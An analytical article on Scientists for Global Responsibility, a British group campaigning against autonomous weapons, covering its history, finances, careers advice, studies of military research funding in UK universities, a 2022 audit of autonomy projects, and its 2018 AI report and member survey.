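# Scientists for Global Responsibility: campaigning against autonomous weapons and military AI

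## The organisation, its members and how it works

Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) is a British membership organisation of scientists, engineers, architects and other professionals who want science and technology to serve peace, social justice and the environment. It researches, campaigns and produces educational material, mostly on military matters, climate change and the influence of funders on science. SGR supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It is relevant to the debate on military AI because it looks at the laboratories, funders and employers behind the technology, and at the people who have to decide whether to work for them.

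An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This includes a drone that patrols an area and picks its own targets, but not a missile that flies to a target its operator has chosen. Other writers call these weapons LAWS, AWS or, borrowing the campaigners' phrase, "killer robots". Campaigners want every weapon to remain under meaningful human control, meaning that a person must understand and decide each use of force. States dispute what this standard requires. Dual-use research can serve both civilian and military purposes. For example, software that coordinates drones can help to map a flood or direct an attack, so an engineer may contribute to a weapon without joining an arms company.

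### Origins in the peace movement

SGR grew out of the campaigns against nuclear weapons of the early 1980s. According to its anniversary history (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2012), Mike Pentz, a professor of physics at the Open University, advertised in *New Scientist* in 1981 for a conference to found a scientific organisation against nuclear war. The conference drew more than 100 people and led to Scientists Against Nuclear Arms (SANA). SANA's members challenged official information about the nuclear threat, and their book *London After the Bomb*, on what an attack would do to the city, sold about 28,000 copies. Two other predecessors of SGR, Electronics and Computing for Peace and Psychologists for Peace, date from 1982, according to SGR's "family tree".

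After the Cold War, the three groups reconsidered their purpose. On 21 June 1992, at a conference in London, they merged to form SGR and took on the wider aim of promoting ethical science and technology. SGR's *A Brief History* attributes this change to the break-up of the Soviet Union and a growing awareness of climate change. SGR also gained many members from the British Society for Social Responsibility in Science, a group active on science policy since 1969, whose members voted to dissolve it at around this time. Architects and Engineers for Social Responsibility merged with SGR in October 2005, after a joint meeting of more than 80 people approved the move.

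### People, size and money

Philip Webber, a physicist and co-author of *London After the Bomb*, has chaired SGR since its creation, apart from a break between 2001 and 2003. SGR's *Staff and Directors* page now lists him as co-chair with Jan Maskell, an occupational psychologist. Stuart Parkinson became the first executive director in 2003. As a student he had worked on military engineering projects during an industrial placement, came to doubt the ethics of that career, and took a doctorate in climate modelling instead. Chris Langley did the early research on military funding, beginning with the report *Soldiers in the Laboratory* in 2005. Andrew Simms, the assistant director, has a background in political economy and wrote SGR's 2018 report on AI. Philip Inglesant, an adviser to the board, also writes on AI for SGR. He teaches and researches responsible innovation, and was active in Electronics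 and Computing for Peace before the merger.

In late 2026 SGR advertised for a new executive director, with applications closing on 9 November and interviews in the week of 23 November. *SGR seeks a new Executive Director* lists the job as 15 hours a week at 40% of a £42,123 salary, or roughly £16,850 a year, which gives a fair idea of the organisation's scale. SGR's staff page still lists Parkinson as director and names no successor.

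SGR had about 600 members in 2005. Its *New ethical careers briefings tackle military and corporate involvement in science* (2006) put the number at about 850 in January 2006, shortly after the architects and engineers joined. Membership reached about 1,000 by November 2011, according to SGR's job advertisement *Researcher on Science and Militarism* (2011), and was about the same in 2013. It had dropped to 750 by 2018 and to 700 by November 2021. The two latest counts, 589 in February 2025 and 562 a year later, include "supporters" as well as members, so the number of full members may be lower.

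SGR's staff grew to seven in 2022, according to Parkinson's *30 years of SGR* (2022). Most of these jobs are small, and a fundraising appeal described "a handful of part-time staff (and volunteers)" (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2023). Everyone has worked from home since September 2024, when SGR stopped renting an office in Lancaster.

In the year to February 2026 SGR had an income of £80,828 and spent £78,261, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Grants brought in £55,999, or 69% of the income, and subscriptions £15,387. The largest single grant was £20,000 from the Network for Social Change Charitable Trust for work on military influence in science education. The Marmot Charitable Trust gave £15,000 for research on climate change and the military. SGR says it relies on subscriptions and donations for its basic running costs, but in 2025-26 these and the annual appeal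 came to only about half of its core costs. Part of the appeal money arrived late and will count towards the following year.

SGR's *Our policy on sources of funding* (2024) rules out money from arms companies, armed forces, defence ministries and fossil fuel companies. The policy matters because SGR criticises universities and professional bodies for taking such money. SGR's own funders are not all politically neutral, however. In the five years to December 2024, they included the National Lottery Climate Action Fund and The Left in the European Parliament, a political group.

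Two of the funders have close personal links to SGR. Simms co-founded the New Weather Institute, which gave £15,000 in 2024-25 for research on the climate impact of sport and published the results jointly with SGR. Webber chairs the Martin Ryle Trust, a charity that pursues its aims mainly by supporting SGR. The trust's *Trustees' Annual Report* (2025) lists grants to SGR of £55,851 for the year to June 2025, far more than SGR attributes to the trust in either of the overlapping financial years. The difference probably arises because the trust also passes on money that other donors intended for SGR, since it keeps a restricted fund for SGR and records donations and recovered tax. If so, adding the two sets of figures together would count some of the money twice.

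### *Responsible Science* and the place of AI in SGR's output

SGR's main regular publication is *Responsible Science*, a journal that comes with membership. It replaced the *SGR Newsletter* in 2019, after nearly 50 editions, with Simms and Parkinson as editors. Each issue has about 30 pages of feature articles, book reviews and news of SGR's activities. Staff, directors and advisers write many of the features, and SGR invites outside contributors to write the rest. The seventh issue (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2025) had contributions from the Green peer Natalie Bennett and the energy researcher Mark Z. Jacobson.

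SGR presents *Responsible Science* as a place to explore ethical challenges. Its description of the journal does not mention the peer review used by academic journals, in which independent specialists can demand changes to a manuscript or recommend rejecting it. The articles are closer to informed commentary than to tested research findings, though they carry references and their authors often know their field well. A guest article does not necessarily state SGR's policy. Scientists for Global Responsibility (2006) warned readers of its booklet of career case studies that contributors' views were not necessarily its own, and the same caution makes sense for the journal.

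SGR's *Responsible Science no. 8* (2026) appeared in April 2026 with 11 features, on subjects including military spending and carbon emissions, the football World Cup, the Winter Olympics, American nuclear bombs for the Royal Air Force, and the history of the ban on chemical weapons. Two features deal mainly with AI. Inglesant covers the civilian AI industry's growth, data centres and deregulation, and James Parr, the founder of Trillium Technologies, asks whether an "Intelligence Age" has arrived. A third article, by Laura Shewan, SGR's campaigner on science education, is about ties between universities and arms companies. SGR had already put Shewan (2025), *Disciplining dissent*, online in November 2025. No title in the issue refers to autonomous weapons.

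The rest of the year's work has a similar balance. Between March 2025 and February 2026 SGR published three reports on the carbon footprint of sport, with much on sponsorship by oil companies and airlines, and two on the greenhouse gas emissions of armed forces. Webber updated an introductory guide to nuclear weapons for the 80th anniversary of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The annual report mentions autonomous weapons once, in a sentence about Nico Edwards, a director, who visited the DSEI arms fair in London to collect evidence for a PhD on how companies market "green" and autonomous weapons. SGR's *ResponsibleSci blog* carried ten posts between May 2025 and May 2026, and judging by their summaries, none was about AI. In July 2026 SGR published another large report, on the carbon reduction plans of 26 nations' militaries.

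SGR's accounts point the same way. The table shows what it spent on its four named projects.

| Project | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Military influence on education | £0 | £9,601 |
| Climate change and the military | £4,821 | £7,750 |
| Sustainable food in North Lancashire | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Climate impact of sport | £6,242 | £5,330 |

AI has no budget line of its own. Neither do nuclear weapons, on which SGR is plainly active, so the missing line does not prove that SGR did no work on AI. Core staff and unpaid contributors can write an article without a project grant. But reports like SGR's on military emissions take months of paid time, and in these two years nobody funded it to write one on military AI.

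### Careers advice and work in schools

SGR has given careers advice for longer than it has studied AI, and it uses this advice to address most directly the people who might build autonomous weapons. The work began before SGR existed, when SANA published *Your Career and the Arms Industry* in 1991, a booklet for young professionals who wanted an alternative to military work. SGR started a broader project in 1999 and published ten booklets and briefings between 2001 and 2006: an introduction, a collection of 12 case studies, and eight short guides to particular fields. SGR's *Ethical careers in science and technology* lists subjects from climate change to animal experiments.

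Two of the guides concern the military. *Unscrambling a space career from military forces* (Webb, 2004) is for students interested in space careers, where civilian and military work often overlap. *Scientists or soldiers?* (Langley, 2006) is an eight-page briefing that covers military work as a whole. It explains how Britain's position as a major military power affects research, teaching and new technology, gives tips on avoiding military work, and describes openings in peace-building, disarmament and cleaner energy.

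Demand seems to have been healthy. SGR had distributed over 8,500 copies by January 2006 and over 33,000 by June 2012. Most of the 33,000 were downloads, but more than 6,000 were printed copies given to visitors at university careers fairs. In 2022 Parkinson gave a total of about 50,000 over 15 years. These figures don't show how many readers turned down a military job as a result.

A web resource has since replaced the briefings. Maskell developed it, and SGR launched it in November 2021 with *Announcing Globally Responsible Careers in STEM* (2021) (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). A graduate engineer offered a job writing navigation software for drones, for example, would first consider what they want from a career and what type of work appeals to them. They would then decide how much each of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals matters to them, which SGR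 uses as a checklist of ethical concerns. From their answers they would draw up personal "Career Principles", with prompts such as "What is my responsibility?" and "What would I / would I not compromise on?" The resource also includes case studies of what others have done.

These questions are general, and the graduate would have to add the ones that matter most for dual-use work, such as who is paying for the software and who else could buy it. SGR's *Guide to the Issues*, which accompanies the resource, is of limited help here. Its section on the peace and justice goal covers arms control and the illegal arms trade but not autonomous weapons. SGR also blames militarism there for poverty, environmental damage, crime and terrorism, but the only support listed for these large claims is one article on militarism and health. The careers suggested under the same goal include cyber security analyst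 and data analyst. Armed forces and arms companies hire both, so the job title alone is little guide to whether the work is military. SGR's *Globally Responsible Careers in STEM* (2021) has more useful advice, encouraging readers to choose a sector or employer on ethical grounds. Parkinson has also urged scientists, in *Optics & Photonics News*, to learn about the wider context of their discipline from the start of their careers.

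SGR began its annual Science4Society Week for younger pupils in 2015. Scientists for Global Responsibility (2021) described the programme as an alternative to science activities funded by the arms or fossil fuel industries. By 2021, Maskell's related workshops on sustainable living had reached 1,117 students.

In September 2025 SGR hired Shewan for nine months for its newest project, which targets the sponsors themselves and addresses what SGR calls the militarisation of science education. The job description, SGR's *Campaigner* (2025), listed video interviews with scientists and engineers who had left or avoided military work, and short briefings on ethical issues, with military uses of AI as one possible topic. By February 2026 Shewan had written several articles, joined protests at the DSEI fair and promoted the careers material to students, but the interviews were still in preparation.

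In one of the articles, Shewan (2026) argued that the government and the arms industry are using schools to make military activity seem normal. The evidence includes £70 million of new funding for school cadet forces and a travelling science show, lately featuring "robot dogs", from BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company. Shewan's figure of over 5,000 schools a year for the show needs correcting, as ForcesWatch's *Arms Out Of Education*, a project critical of arms companies in schools, gives around 500. The larger figure may be a total for several years, and the argument about influence does not depend on it.

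### Affiliations and the Nobel Peace Prize

On its *About SGR* page, the organisation names one formal affiliation, to the International Network of Engineers and Scientists for Global Responsibility (INES). It also takes part in two international disarmament campaigns, Stop Killer Robots and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Stop Killer Robots is a coalition seeking new international law on autonomous weapons, and SGR supports it through the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

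SGR prints "Part of the campaign awarded the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize" on its journal and annual reports. The wording is accurate, though the prize itself went to ICAN. SGR contributed scientific evidence to the campaign. In 2013 Webber wrote a briefing that used new climate modelling to assess whether using Britain's nuclear weapons could cause a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet. SGR says ICAN used the briefing to help make the case for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Webber also gave expert evidence on the effects of nuclear weapons at the conferences that led up to the treaty, which states agreed in 2017.

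## Studies of military money in UK science and universities

Between 2005 and 2013, SGR published four studies of what the Ministry of Defence (MoD) and arms companies spend on research and development. Two focus on national spending, one on universities and one on individual MoD programmes. None is mainly about AI. The evidence on autonomous weapons comes from a 2021 article in SGR's journal and a 2022 audit by another organisation.

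### The national budget

Chris Langley wrote SGR's *Soldiers in the Laboratory* (2005), which covers the 15 years after the Cold War. Langley worked mainly from published statistics and literature, but also consulted officials, academics and campaigners, including a member of the MoD's statistics agency. The report puts military spending on British research at about £2.7 billion in 2003/04. The MoD paid £2.6 billion of this, or 30% of all public spending on research, and arms companies paid about £100 million. The MoD also employed about 40% of the government's research staff in 1999-2000 (12,047 of 29,677).

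These figures show that the MoD was a very large customer for British science. They give weaker support to Langley's wider conclusion that the military has a "disproportionate effect" on science, because a budget total can't show what researchers would have done with other money. Langley tried to fill this gap with case studies of biology, nanotechnology, missile defence and new nuclear weapons, but not robotics. The case studies pay particular attention to American policy and its effects on Britain.

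SGR asked the government to move between a third and a half of the military research budget to civil work on peace-building, poverty and the environment. That meant moving roughly £870 million to £1.3 billion a year from the MoD's £2.6 billion research budget. SGR called this a first estimate and wanted a public review to decide the exact amount and timetable.

A common argument against such cuts is that military research helps the wider economy. The Royal Society (2015), Britain's national academy of sciences, made this case in its response to a government defence review. It noted that the defence industry directly employed 162,400 people, over a fifth of them in research and development, and added about £8.2 billion to the economy in 2013. The Royal Society was not replying to SGR, and its figures show the size of the industry, while SGR asked whether the same research money would do more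 good elsewhere. Langley had concluded that turning military research into civilian products was expensive and that the results were largely disappointing for the money spent.

In *More Soldiers in the Laboratory* (2007), Langley, Parkinson and Webber updated the report and tried out the new Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from public bodies. They estimated that the MoD's science and technology programme paid universities £22 million in 2005/06. That was less than 1% of the MoD's research budget, but the estimate excluded money from companies, foreign governments and other departments.

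### What universities disclosed

Langley, Parkinson and Webber, in *Behind Closed Doors* (2008), tried to find out how much those other sources added. They studied 16 universities, nine chosen for their known military funding and seven chosen at random from the rest of the sector. They sent freedom of information requests to 14 of them, asking how much money each had received in 2005 and 2006 from the MoD, from its research agency, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), and from seven companies, including BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce. They also asked which departments received the money, what publications and patents resulted, and which posts it paid for.

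Thirteen universities gave usable totals, while Leeds Metropolitan replied that it did not hold the information. Many refused to say which departments received the money or what they had published with it. None gave details of the posts, and some claimed an exemption under the Act. Several universities skipped questions and had another 20 working days to answer each follow-up. The Act does not cover companies, and BAE Systems ignored 11 requests. Cambridge was much more open and already published its funding sources in full.

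Langley and colleagues saw this reluctance as a sign that military and commercial money makes universities secretive, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. None of the vice-chancellors they approached, including those at universities with little military funding, agreed to answer a questionnaire. Senior academics also told them, plausibly, that they were too busy for unsolicited requests.

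The study's best-known finding is that military funding of universities may be up to five times what official statistics show. The 13 universities received an average of about £2.1 million a year, including some from the American military. The latest official figure was £44 million for the whole sector in 2004, or about £400,000 per university.

The estimate of five times the official figure depends heavily on which universities the authors chose. In their table of British funding, the seven universities with known military links average about £3 million each, but the six chosen at random average only about £440,000. The authors acknowledged that their sample was tilted towards well-funded universities. *Study War No More*, a 2007 report by the Fellowship of Reconciliation and Campaign Against Arms Trade, offered a better comparison. It found over £58 million a year going to just 26 universities,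 more than the official total for all of them. If the other 75 or so each received as much as the average for the six chosen at random, the national total would be around £90 million, or twice the official figure. Six universities are a small sample for any estimate, but a twofold undercount is easier to defend than a fivefold one.

Part of the gap also comes from the definition of military money. Langley and colleagues counted all money from the seven companies as military, because they reasoned that firms with such large arms sales would probably put the research to some military use. But Rolls-Royce also makes airliner engines, and they noted that Oxford's total might include civil projects.

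They learned less about how the money affects research. They contacted 78 academics, and about 40% of those without military funding responded, compared with 20% of those with it. Many of those without it feared that military and commercial funders were making research more conformist and less open. However, most of the academics, with or without military funding, felt that commercial funders let researchers get on with their work. Many saw nothing wrong with taking military money for a project that was unlikely to achieve the funder's aims, so long as it supported research they wanted to do anyway.

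The evidence of control was firmer at two university research centres backed by the MoD, where senior staff said they screened publications for "military sensitivity". The authors also compared the output of two researchers in similar departments over three years. The one with military funding produced 11 conference presentations and one journal article, while the one without produced three presentations, four articles and a book chapter. The authors worried about quality because independent experts usually check journal articles before publication but often don't check conference presentations. They admitted that the evidence was only impressionistic, and a comparison of two people is too small to show a general pattern.

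### Sorting the MoD's programmes

SGR examined the national budget again in *Offensive Insecurity* (2013), by Stuart Parkinson, Barnaby Pace and Philip Webber, to find out what the MoD's research money was for. One appendix, SGR's *Frascati classification of research and development*, explains the method. Under the Frascati guidelines, which governments use internationally to define research, the work must include something new, so routine testing and trial production runs do not count.

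SGR sent freedom of information requests to six government departments. At first it requested only "security-related" research, but the term meant different things to different people, so it asked for every research project and did the sorting itself. It requested each project's name, code, description and yearly cost, and asked whether the work was done inside or outside government and whether it was basic research, applied research or development. SGR chose the three financial years from 2008 to 2011, which had the best data.

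Most departments were helpful, but the Home Office refused much of the request on national security grounds. The MoD supplied figures for its equipment programmes and its nuclear weapons, but these did not include about £500 million a year of its research spending. SGR asked repeatedly about this but got no adequate explanation.

SGR labelled each equipment programme as offensive, defensive or general. The table shows total spending under each label, excluding programmes below £1 million. The nuclear figures have their own column because the MoD supplied them separately.

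| Year | Offensive | Defensive | General | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008-09 | £967m | £80m | £304m | £104m |
| 2009-10 | £779m | £89m | £271m | £110m |
| 2010-11 | £782m | £57m | £141m | £103m (estimate) |

About three-quarters of the £3.8 billion that SGR could trace went on offensive technology, if nuclear weapons are counted as offensive. Attack helicopters, the Typhoon fighter and submarines received the most. Drones received £195 million over the three years, but the figures do not separate work on autonomy from work on remotely piloted aircraft.

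Some of the labels are debatable. SGR counted military transport planes as offensive, presumably because they carry troops to distant wars, but counted artillery and a programme called "Indirect Fire Precision Attack" as general. Reversing these choices would hardly change the offensive share. Counting the Typhoon as defensive, since it also intercepts aircraft approaching British airspace, would make more difference, lowering the share to 64%.

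The missing £500 million a year matters even more because, depending on what it paid for, the offensive share of all MoD research could have been anywhere from 54% to 82% on SGR's labels. SGR's case that most of the money went on offensive technology therefore holds unless almost all the missing money was non-offensive and the Typhoon is also reclassified as non-offensive. The gap is a particular problem for anyone interested in autonomous weapons because it may include some of Dstl's own research, where early work on autonomy would be likely to appear.

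*UK nuclear weapons R&D spending* (Parkinson, 2014) gave a fuller estimate for nuclear weapons of £327 million a year, including £106 million for warheads. In the same month, the *Guardian* reported on records of nuclear money in universities that two campaign groups, the Nuclear Information Service and Medact, had obtained. *UK nuclear weapons program provides £8 million to universities yearly* (*Physics Today*, 2014) reported that more than 50 universities received funding from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which maintains Britain's warheads. The two groups believed that the money helped to develop nuclear weapons technology, but a list of payments can't confirm this without details of the projects.

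### Oxford and the 2022 audit

SGR's own list of this work, *Military influence project*, contains no full report after *Offensive Insecurity* and its nuclear addendum. SGR has since relied on talks and articles, several of them about autonomous weapons. Universities were already doing military work on autonomy by 2007, when Langley and colleagues recorded that an MoD-backed centre for autonomous systems had allocated £2.2 million to six universities in a single year.

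Manthorpe Rizatepe (2021), an Oxford law student and Amnesty UK campaigner, wrote about her university in SGR's journal. A freedom of information request in late 2020 had shown that Oxford's engineering department received £129,000 from Rolls-Royce for Tempest, a planned combat aircraft designed to support "scalable autonomy". Oxford had also received over £6 million from Rolls-Royce since 2016, and over £6 million from Dstl in three financial years. In a decade, it received well over £100 million in total from Dstl and companies with a prominent arms business.

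The Tempest payment links Oxford to a military aircraft, but not necessarily to work on its autonomy. Rolls-Royce is best known for engines, so the department may have been working on propulsion. The larger totals are even less specific because they include money from Airbus and other companies with big civilian businesses. Manthorpe Rizatepe acknowledged that it is often hard to tell from a project's title what it contributed to autonomous systems, and that perhaps only a tiny part of the money was relevant.

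A year later, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues, 2022), an audit of individual projects at 12 universities and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. SGR publicised the audit but did not write it. Nico Edwards, SGR's liaison to the campaign, was a contributor. Student researchers searched public sources between July 2021 and March 2022 and interviewed some university staff and students. They found at least 65 projects that might help develop autonomous weapons, and judged 17 of them higher risk.

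The campaign picked the 13 institutions for their technical expertise and their links to the MoD and arms companies, so the numbers do not describe British universities in general. The numbers are also incomplete for the 13, as the authors believed there was considerably more relevant work.

Griffiths and colleagues used a scale with three levels of risk:

- **Higher:** the project's purpose is to contribute to weapons, targeting or a military tactic such as swarming, it could make weapons more automated, and its funder is an MoD agency or a contractor with a record in military autonomy.
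- **Medium:** the research is dual-use and could contribute to autonomous weapons if nobody controls how others use it. Software for self-driving cars is the authors' example.
- **Lower:** the research has no obvious military use in autonomous technology, as with a project to design regulations.

Projects with too little public information went into a separate category.

One of the higher-risk projects was "Flexible autonomy for swarm robotics", at the Turing Institute and the University of Southampton. The researchers were developing algorithms to coordinate groups of robots, and interfaces to help operators follow what the robots were doing. They hoped to have up to 100 robots work "with minimal human oversight". Swarming is on the audit's list of military tactics, and such software could make a group of armed drones more autonomous. The project's partner was Thales, a French defence company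 that has developed autonomous swarms.

The project does not fit the scale as exactly as its rating suggests. Its stated purpose was disaster response, and Thales's examples concerned drones in that setting. The audit lists the project's funding as unknown, so Thales meets the test for a funder only if being a partner is enough. The rating is a reasonable warning about how the technology could be used, but it is not evidence that anyone planned to build a weapon. Edwards (2023) did not make this distinction when summarising the audit for SGR's journal, and described the 17 projects as research whose purpose was to contribute directly to weapons or military capabilities.

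That description fits some of the other projects much better. The European Defence Agency paid Cranfield University €434,000 for EuroSWARM, a project to let groups of drones divide up tasks and operate independently. Dstl put £3.2 million into a study of future combat vehicles at Cranfield, which got the same rating even though much of it concerned wheels and running gear for both crewed and autonomous vehicles. An Imperial College project to detect vehicles in drone images is closer to finding targets, but it was left unrated for lack of information, so the ratings reflect who is visibly funding a project as well as what the technology can do.

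A doctoral project linked to the University of Edinburgh shows how broad the medium category is. It developed ways for a software agent to detect when its predictions about other agents were unreliable, so that it could correct them or ask for clarification. The project's only known partner was UKRI, the main public funder of British research. The method could help a weapon operate alone, but could equally be used to make a machine hand a decision back to a person. Griffiths and colleagues did not claim that all the projects on their list were contributing to autonomous weapons, and they offered to revise a rating if a university supplied more information.

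### From funding to weapons

Critics who argue that military funding of universities leads to autonomous weapons have to show that funders shape the research and that the results are then used in such weapons. There is suggestive evidence that funders shape research. Griffiths and colleagues noted that arms companies supply only a small part of a university's income, but that the money is concentrated in fields such as engineering, computing and physics, where a department may depend on it. At Cranfield, BAE Systems has paid for projects and also helped to develop a master's degree in applied AI. However, the academics who told SGR in 2008 that commercial funders did not interfere with their work were in a good position to know, even if they also had a reason to say so.

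Universities have few rules to limit this influence. The auditors found no mention of autonomous weapons or military research in the research ethics policies of any of the 13 institutions. This is probably the audit's most useful result, since it does not depend on anyone's estimate of risk. The auditors also reported that researchers were often unaware that others could put their work to military use. None of the universities fully answered a freedom of information request, and Edwards says few replied when the campaign later wrote to their heads.

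There is much less evidence that the results are used in weapons. Langley and colleagues warned in 2007 that military research is "notoriously difficult to link with specific weapon development", partly because civilian and military work overlap heavily. The auditors did not trace any of the 65 projects to a finished autonomous weapon, and they accepted that none of the MoD's current projects was intended to produce one. They were concerned that the MoD could later combine the separate pieces.

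Whether it could do so depends partly on who owns the results. In 2007 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which distributes public money for research, was supporting 96 projects with BAE Systems and had committed £79 million to them. Langley and colleagues understood from the council that the company and the research group in such a partnership agreed the terms for intellectual property and publication between themselves. Many of the academics they interviewed believed their university's intellectual property policy would protect them. The contracts would show how far it did, but BAE Systems never answered SGR's questions about its partnerships. Manthorpe Rizatepe proposed that universities ask funders for a contractual guarantee that nobody will use the research in autonomous weapons, which she thought would be easier to get than a ban on military money.

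## The 2018 AI report, its member survey and the arguments against autonomous weapons

SGR has published one report on AI, *Artificial intelligence* (Simms and Parkinson, 2018). *Artificial intelligence* argues for banning autonomous weapons and presents a survey of SGR's members and supporters. It also discusses driverless cars, digital assistants, facial recognition, online political manipulation and job losses. Apart from the survey, its evidence comes from press reports, books and other people's research.

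### The military argument

Simms and Parkinson first question the promise of quick victory, comparing the "Third Offset Strategy" that the Pentagon announced in 2014 with earlier hopes for new weapons. The strategy aimed to keep America's military dominance through big data, autonomous systems and robotics. Before the First World War, strategists expected railways and quick-firing artillery to make wars short. Later, supporters of air power expected bombing to force a rapid surrender. Both groups were wrong, and Simms and Parkinson think overconfidence in technology also helped prolong the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

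This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a short war. It is weaker evidence on whether autonomous weapons are worse than other new weapons, since the same argument would have counted against railways. The argument also omits wars that the better-equipped side won quickly, such as the Gulf War of 1991.

Simms and Parkinson also worry that the weapons would spread. Small armed drones are cheap, so if states used autonomous ones widely, dictators and armed groups would soon have them too. They say the technology already existed in 2018 for a drone to use facial recognition to find and kill a particular person. Other drones could hunt members of a particular group, though they would make many mistakes, and hackers might interfere with a state's own drones.

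The report uses this risk to explain why a powerful state might want a ban. Citing the physicist Max Tegmark, it says the United States supported the chemical weapons treaty partly because it saw these weapons as more useful to its enemies than to itself. Cheap autonomous drones could be similar. This is probably the report's best argument, because it does not depend on governments being altruistic. It would be less convincing to a government that expected its own drones to remain much better than the copies.

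The last part of the argument concerns nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia keep hundreds of them on high alert, ready to launch if sensors appear to detect an attack. A president would have only minutes to decide, and a faulty sensor or computer error could make the information wrong. Simms and Parkinson fear that an enemy could also plant malware in these systems, and that machine learning would make such malware more sophisticated. Armed forces often keep such computers off the internet, but this does not fully protect them. The Stuxnet virus damaged Iranian nuclear facilities in 2010 even though their computers were also kept off the internet.

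A ban on autonomous weapons would not deal with this danger, because a president misled by malware in a warning system still decides whether to launch. Preventing it would need a different agreement. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts proposed a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026).

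### Two demands and a pause

In the report, Simms and Parkinson call for a ban on developing and deploying autonomous weapons. They want the British government to support it through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states have discussed the subject since 2014. They also want 20% of AI research and development budgets to be spent on assessing the benefits and harms of new applications and finding ways to prevent the harms. A £10 million project to develop drone navigation would spend £2 million on this. They do not explain why they chose 20%, or whether the rule would cover companies as well as public funders.

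They also argue for a pause in the spread of AI, especially in defence and state security, so that regulators can catch up. They base this on five principles from a House of Lords committee, which include developing AI for the common good and never giving it the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. They say nobody could guarantee any of the five in 2018.

That test is very demanding. Nobody can guarantee that a technology will serve the common good, so the test would also delay the medical uses of AI that the report describes as promising. The principle about the power to hurt people would by itself rule out autonomous weapons.

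### The survey

SGR received 82 responses to its survey, 85% from members and the rest from other supporters. This means about 70 of SGR's 750 members took part, just under a tenth. The table gives the results of the eight multiple-choice questions, one of which had three parts.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Power of corporations and citizens | 94% expected corporations to gain power, 1% citizens |
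| Economic benefits | 94% expected corporations to benefit more, 1% citizens |
| Control over one's own life | 88% felt less in control, 4% more, 8% no change |
| Developers' ability to predict consequences | 83% "poor" or "not possible", 8% "good" or "very good" |
| How much must go wrong to cause significant harm | 71% "not much" or "very little"; a further 19% said AI could not be successfully regulated |
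| Chance of things going badly wrong with driverless cars | 84% high or medium |
| The same for digital assistants | 82% high or medium |
| The same for autonomous weapons | 89% high, 8.5% medium |
| Regulation | 96% wanted more |
| The future AI will create | 82% dystopian, 14% unchanged, 5% utopian |

The survey ended with an open question about the biggest issue with AI. The published answers include accidental war, greater inequality, the pursuit of profit, and machines that develop goals of their own.

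Seventy-three respondents, or 89%, saw a high chance of things going badly wrong with autonomous weapons. Most of them belonged to an organisation that campaigns on military technology. The survey was voluntary, and those most worried about AI probably had the strongest reason to take part. One respondent mentioned belonging to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which seeks a ban. About 680 members did not respond, so the survey is a poor guide even to opinion within SGR.

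The survey cannot be taken to represent the views of scientists in general or of AI specialists. The report describes it as an "expert sounding", and SGR's members do have relevant training. About half come from the natural sciences, and engineers and IT professionals form the next largest group. But the report does not show how many respondents had worked on AI or weapons, and a chemist, for example, has no special knowledge of how a drone identifies its target.

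The wording may also have affected the results. The introduction described AI as increasingly "planned for and deployed", and gave autonomous weapons on the battlefield as an example. Respondents who thought these weapons were a distant possibility might have changed their minds before the first question. That question set corporations against citizens, and the next one began "As a consequence of the above", so people had corporate power in mind before they were asked about weapons.

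Some answer options left little room for moderate views. Respondents who expected AI to make life slightly worse had to choose between "dystopian" and "unchanged". The options for weapons were high, medium or low, with no timeframe and no definition of "badly wrong", so some respondents may have imagined a malfunction and others a weapon that works perfectly for a dictator.

The comparison between technologies is more useful because the same people rated all three. Of the respondents, 89% saw a high chance of things going badly wrong with autonomous weapons, compared with no more than 56% for digital assistants and no more than 51% for driverless cars. They were worried about AI in general, but more worried about weapons.

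### Can a machine follow the laws of war?

SGR had published on military robots for more than a decade before the survey. SGR's *AI & robotics* lists a 2007 article by Chris Langley on robotics and the military, Noel Sharkey's "The grim reality of robots at war" from 2008, and a 2015 blog post by Lucy Suchman on intervening in the "rise" of lethal autonomous weapons.

Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, returned to the subject in SGR's newsletter with *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous* (Sharkey, 2011). The article sets out three legal problems. The first is distinction, the rule that armed forces must not attack civilians, prisoners or the wounded. A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the law has no definition of a civilian precise enough for a computer to apply. Soldiers have to use common sense, which Sharkey said computers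 lacked. He added that sensors at the time could just about recognise a human shape.

The second problem is proportionality. Before an attack, a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. If a drone finds an enemy lorry beside a busy clinic, the value of the lorry depends on what it carries and how the battle is going. Sharkey knew of no way to calculate how many civilian deaths would be too many.

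The third argument is about accountability. Soldiers make mistakes and commit crimes, but a court can punish them. If a robot kills the wrong person, the blame could lie with the manufacturer, the programmer, the commander, the operator or even an enemy who interfered with it. Machine learning makes blame harder to assign, because a system that learns from examples can behave in ways its programmers did not foresee.

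The claims about technology have dated more than those about law. *Lethal and autonomous* (Burt, 2019) already describes Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used image recognition to process drone video. Today's AI can also do much of the everyday reasoning that Sharkey thought beyond computers. But a drone still has to determine whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender, perhaps from poor video and while an enemy tries to deceive it. None of SGR's articles tests how well current systems do this. Even if they do it very well, the question of who is responsible for a wrongful death remains.

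### Predictions and weapons in use

Sharkey also forecast, based on American and British military plans, that robots would first fly by themselves and later choose their own targets. People would move from being "in the loop", where they decide on each attack, to "on the loop", where they monitor a machine and may be able to call it off. He said that all armed robots in use in 2011 were remotely piloted, and he had counted 51 countries that were buying or developing military robots.

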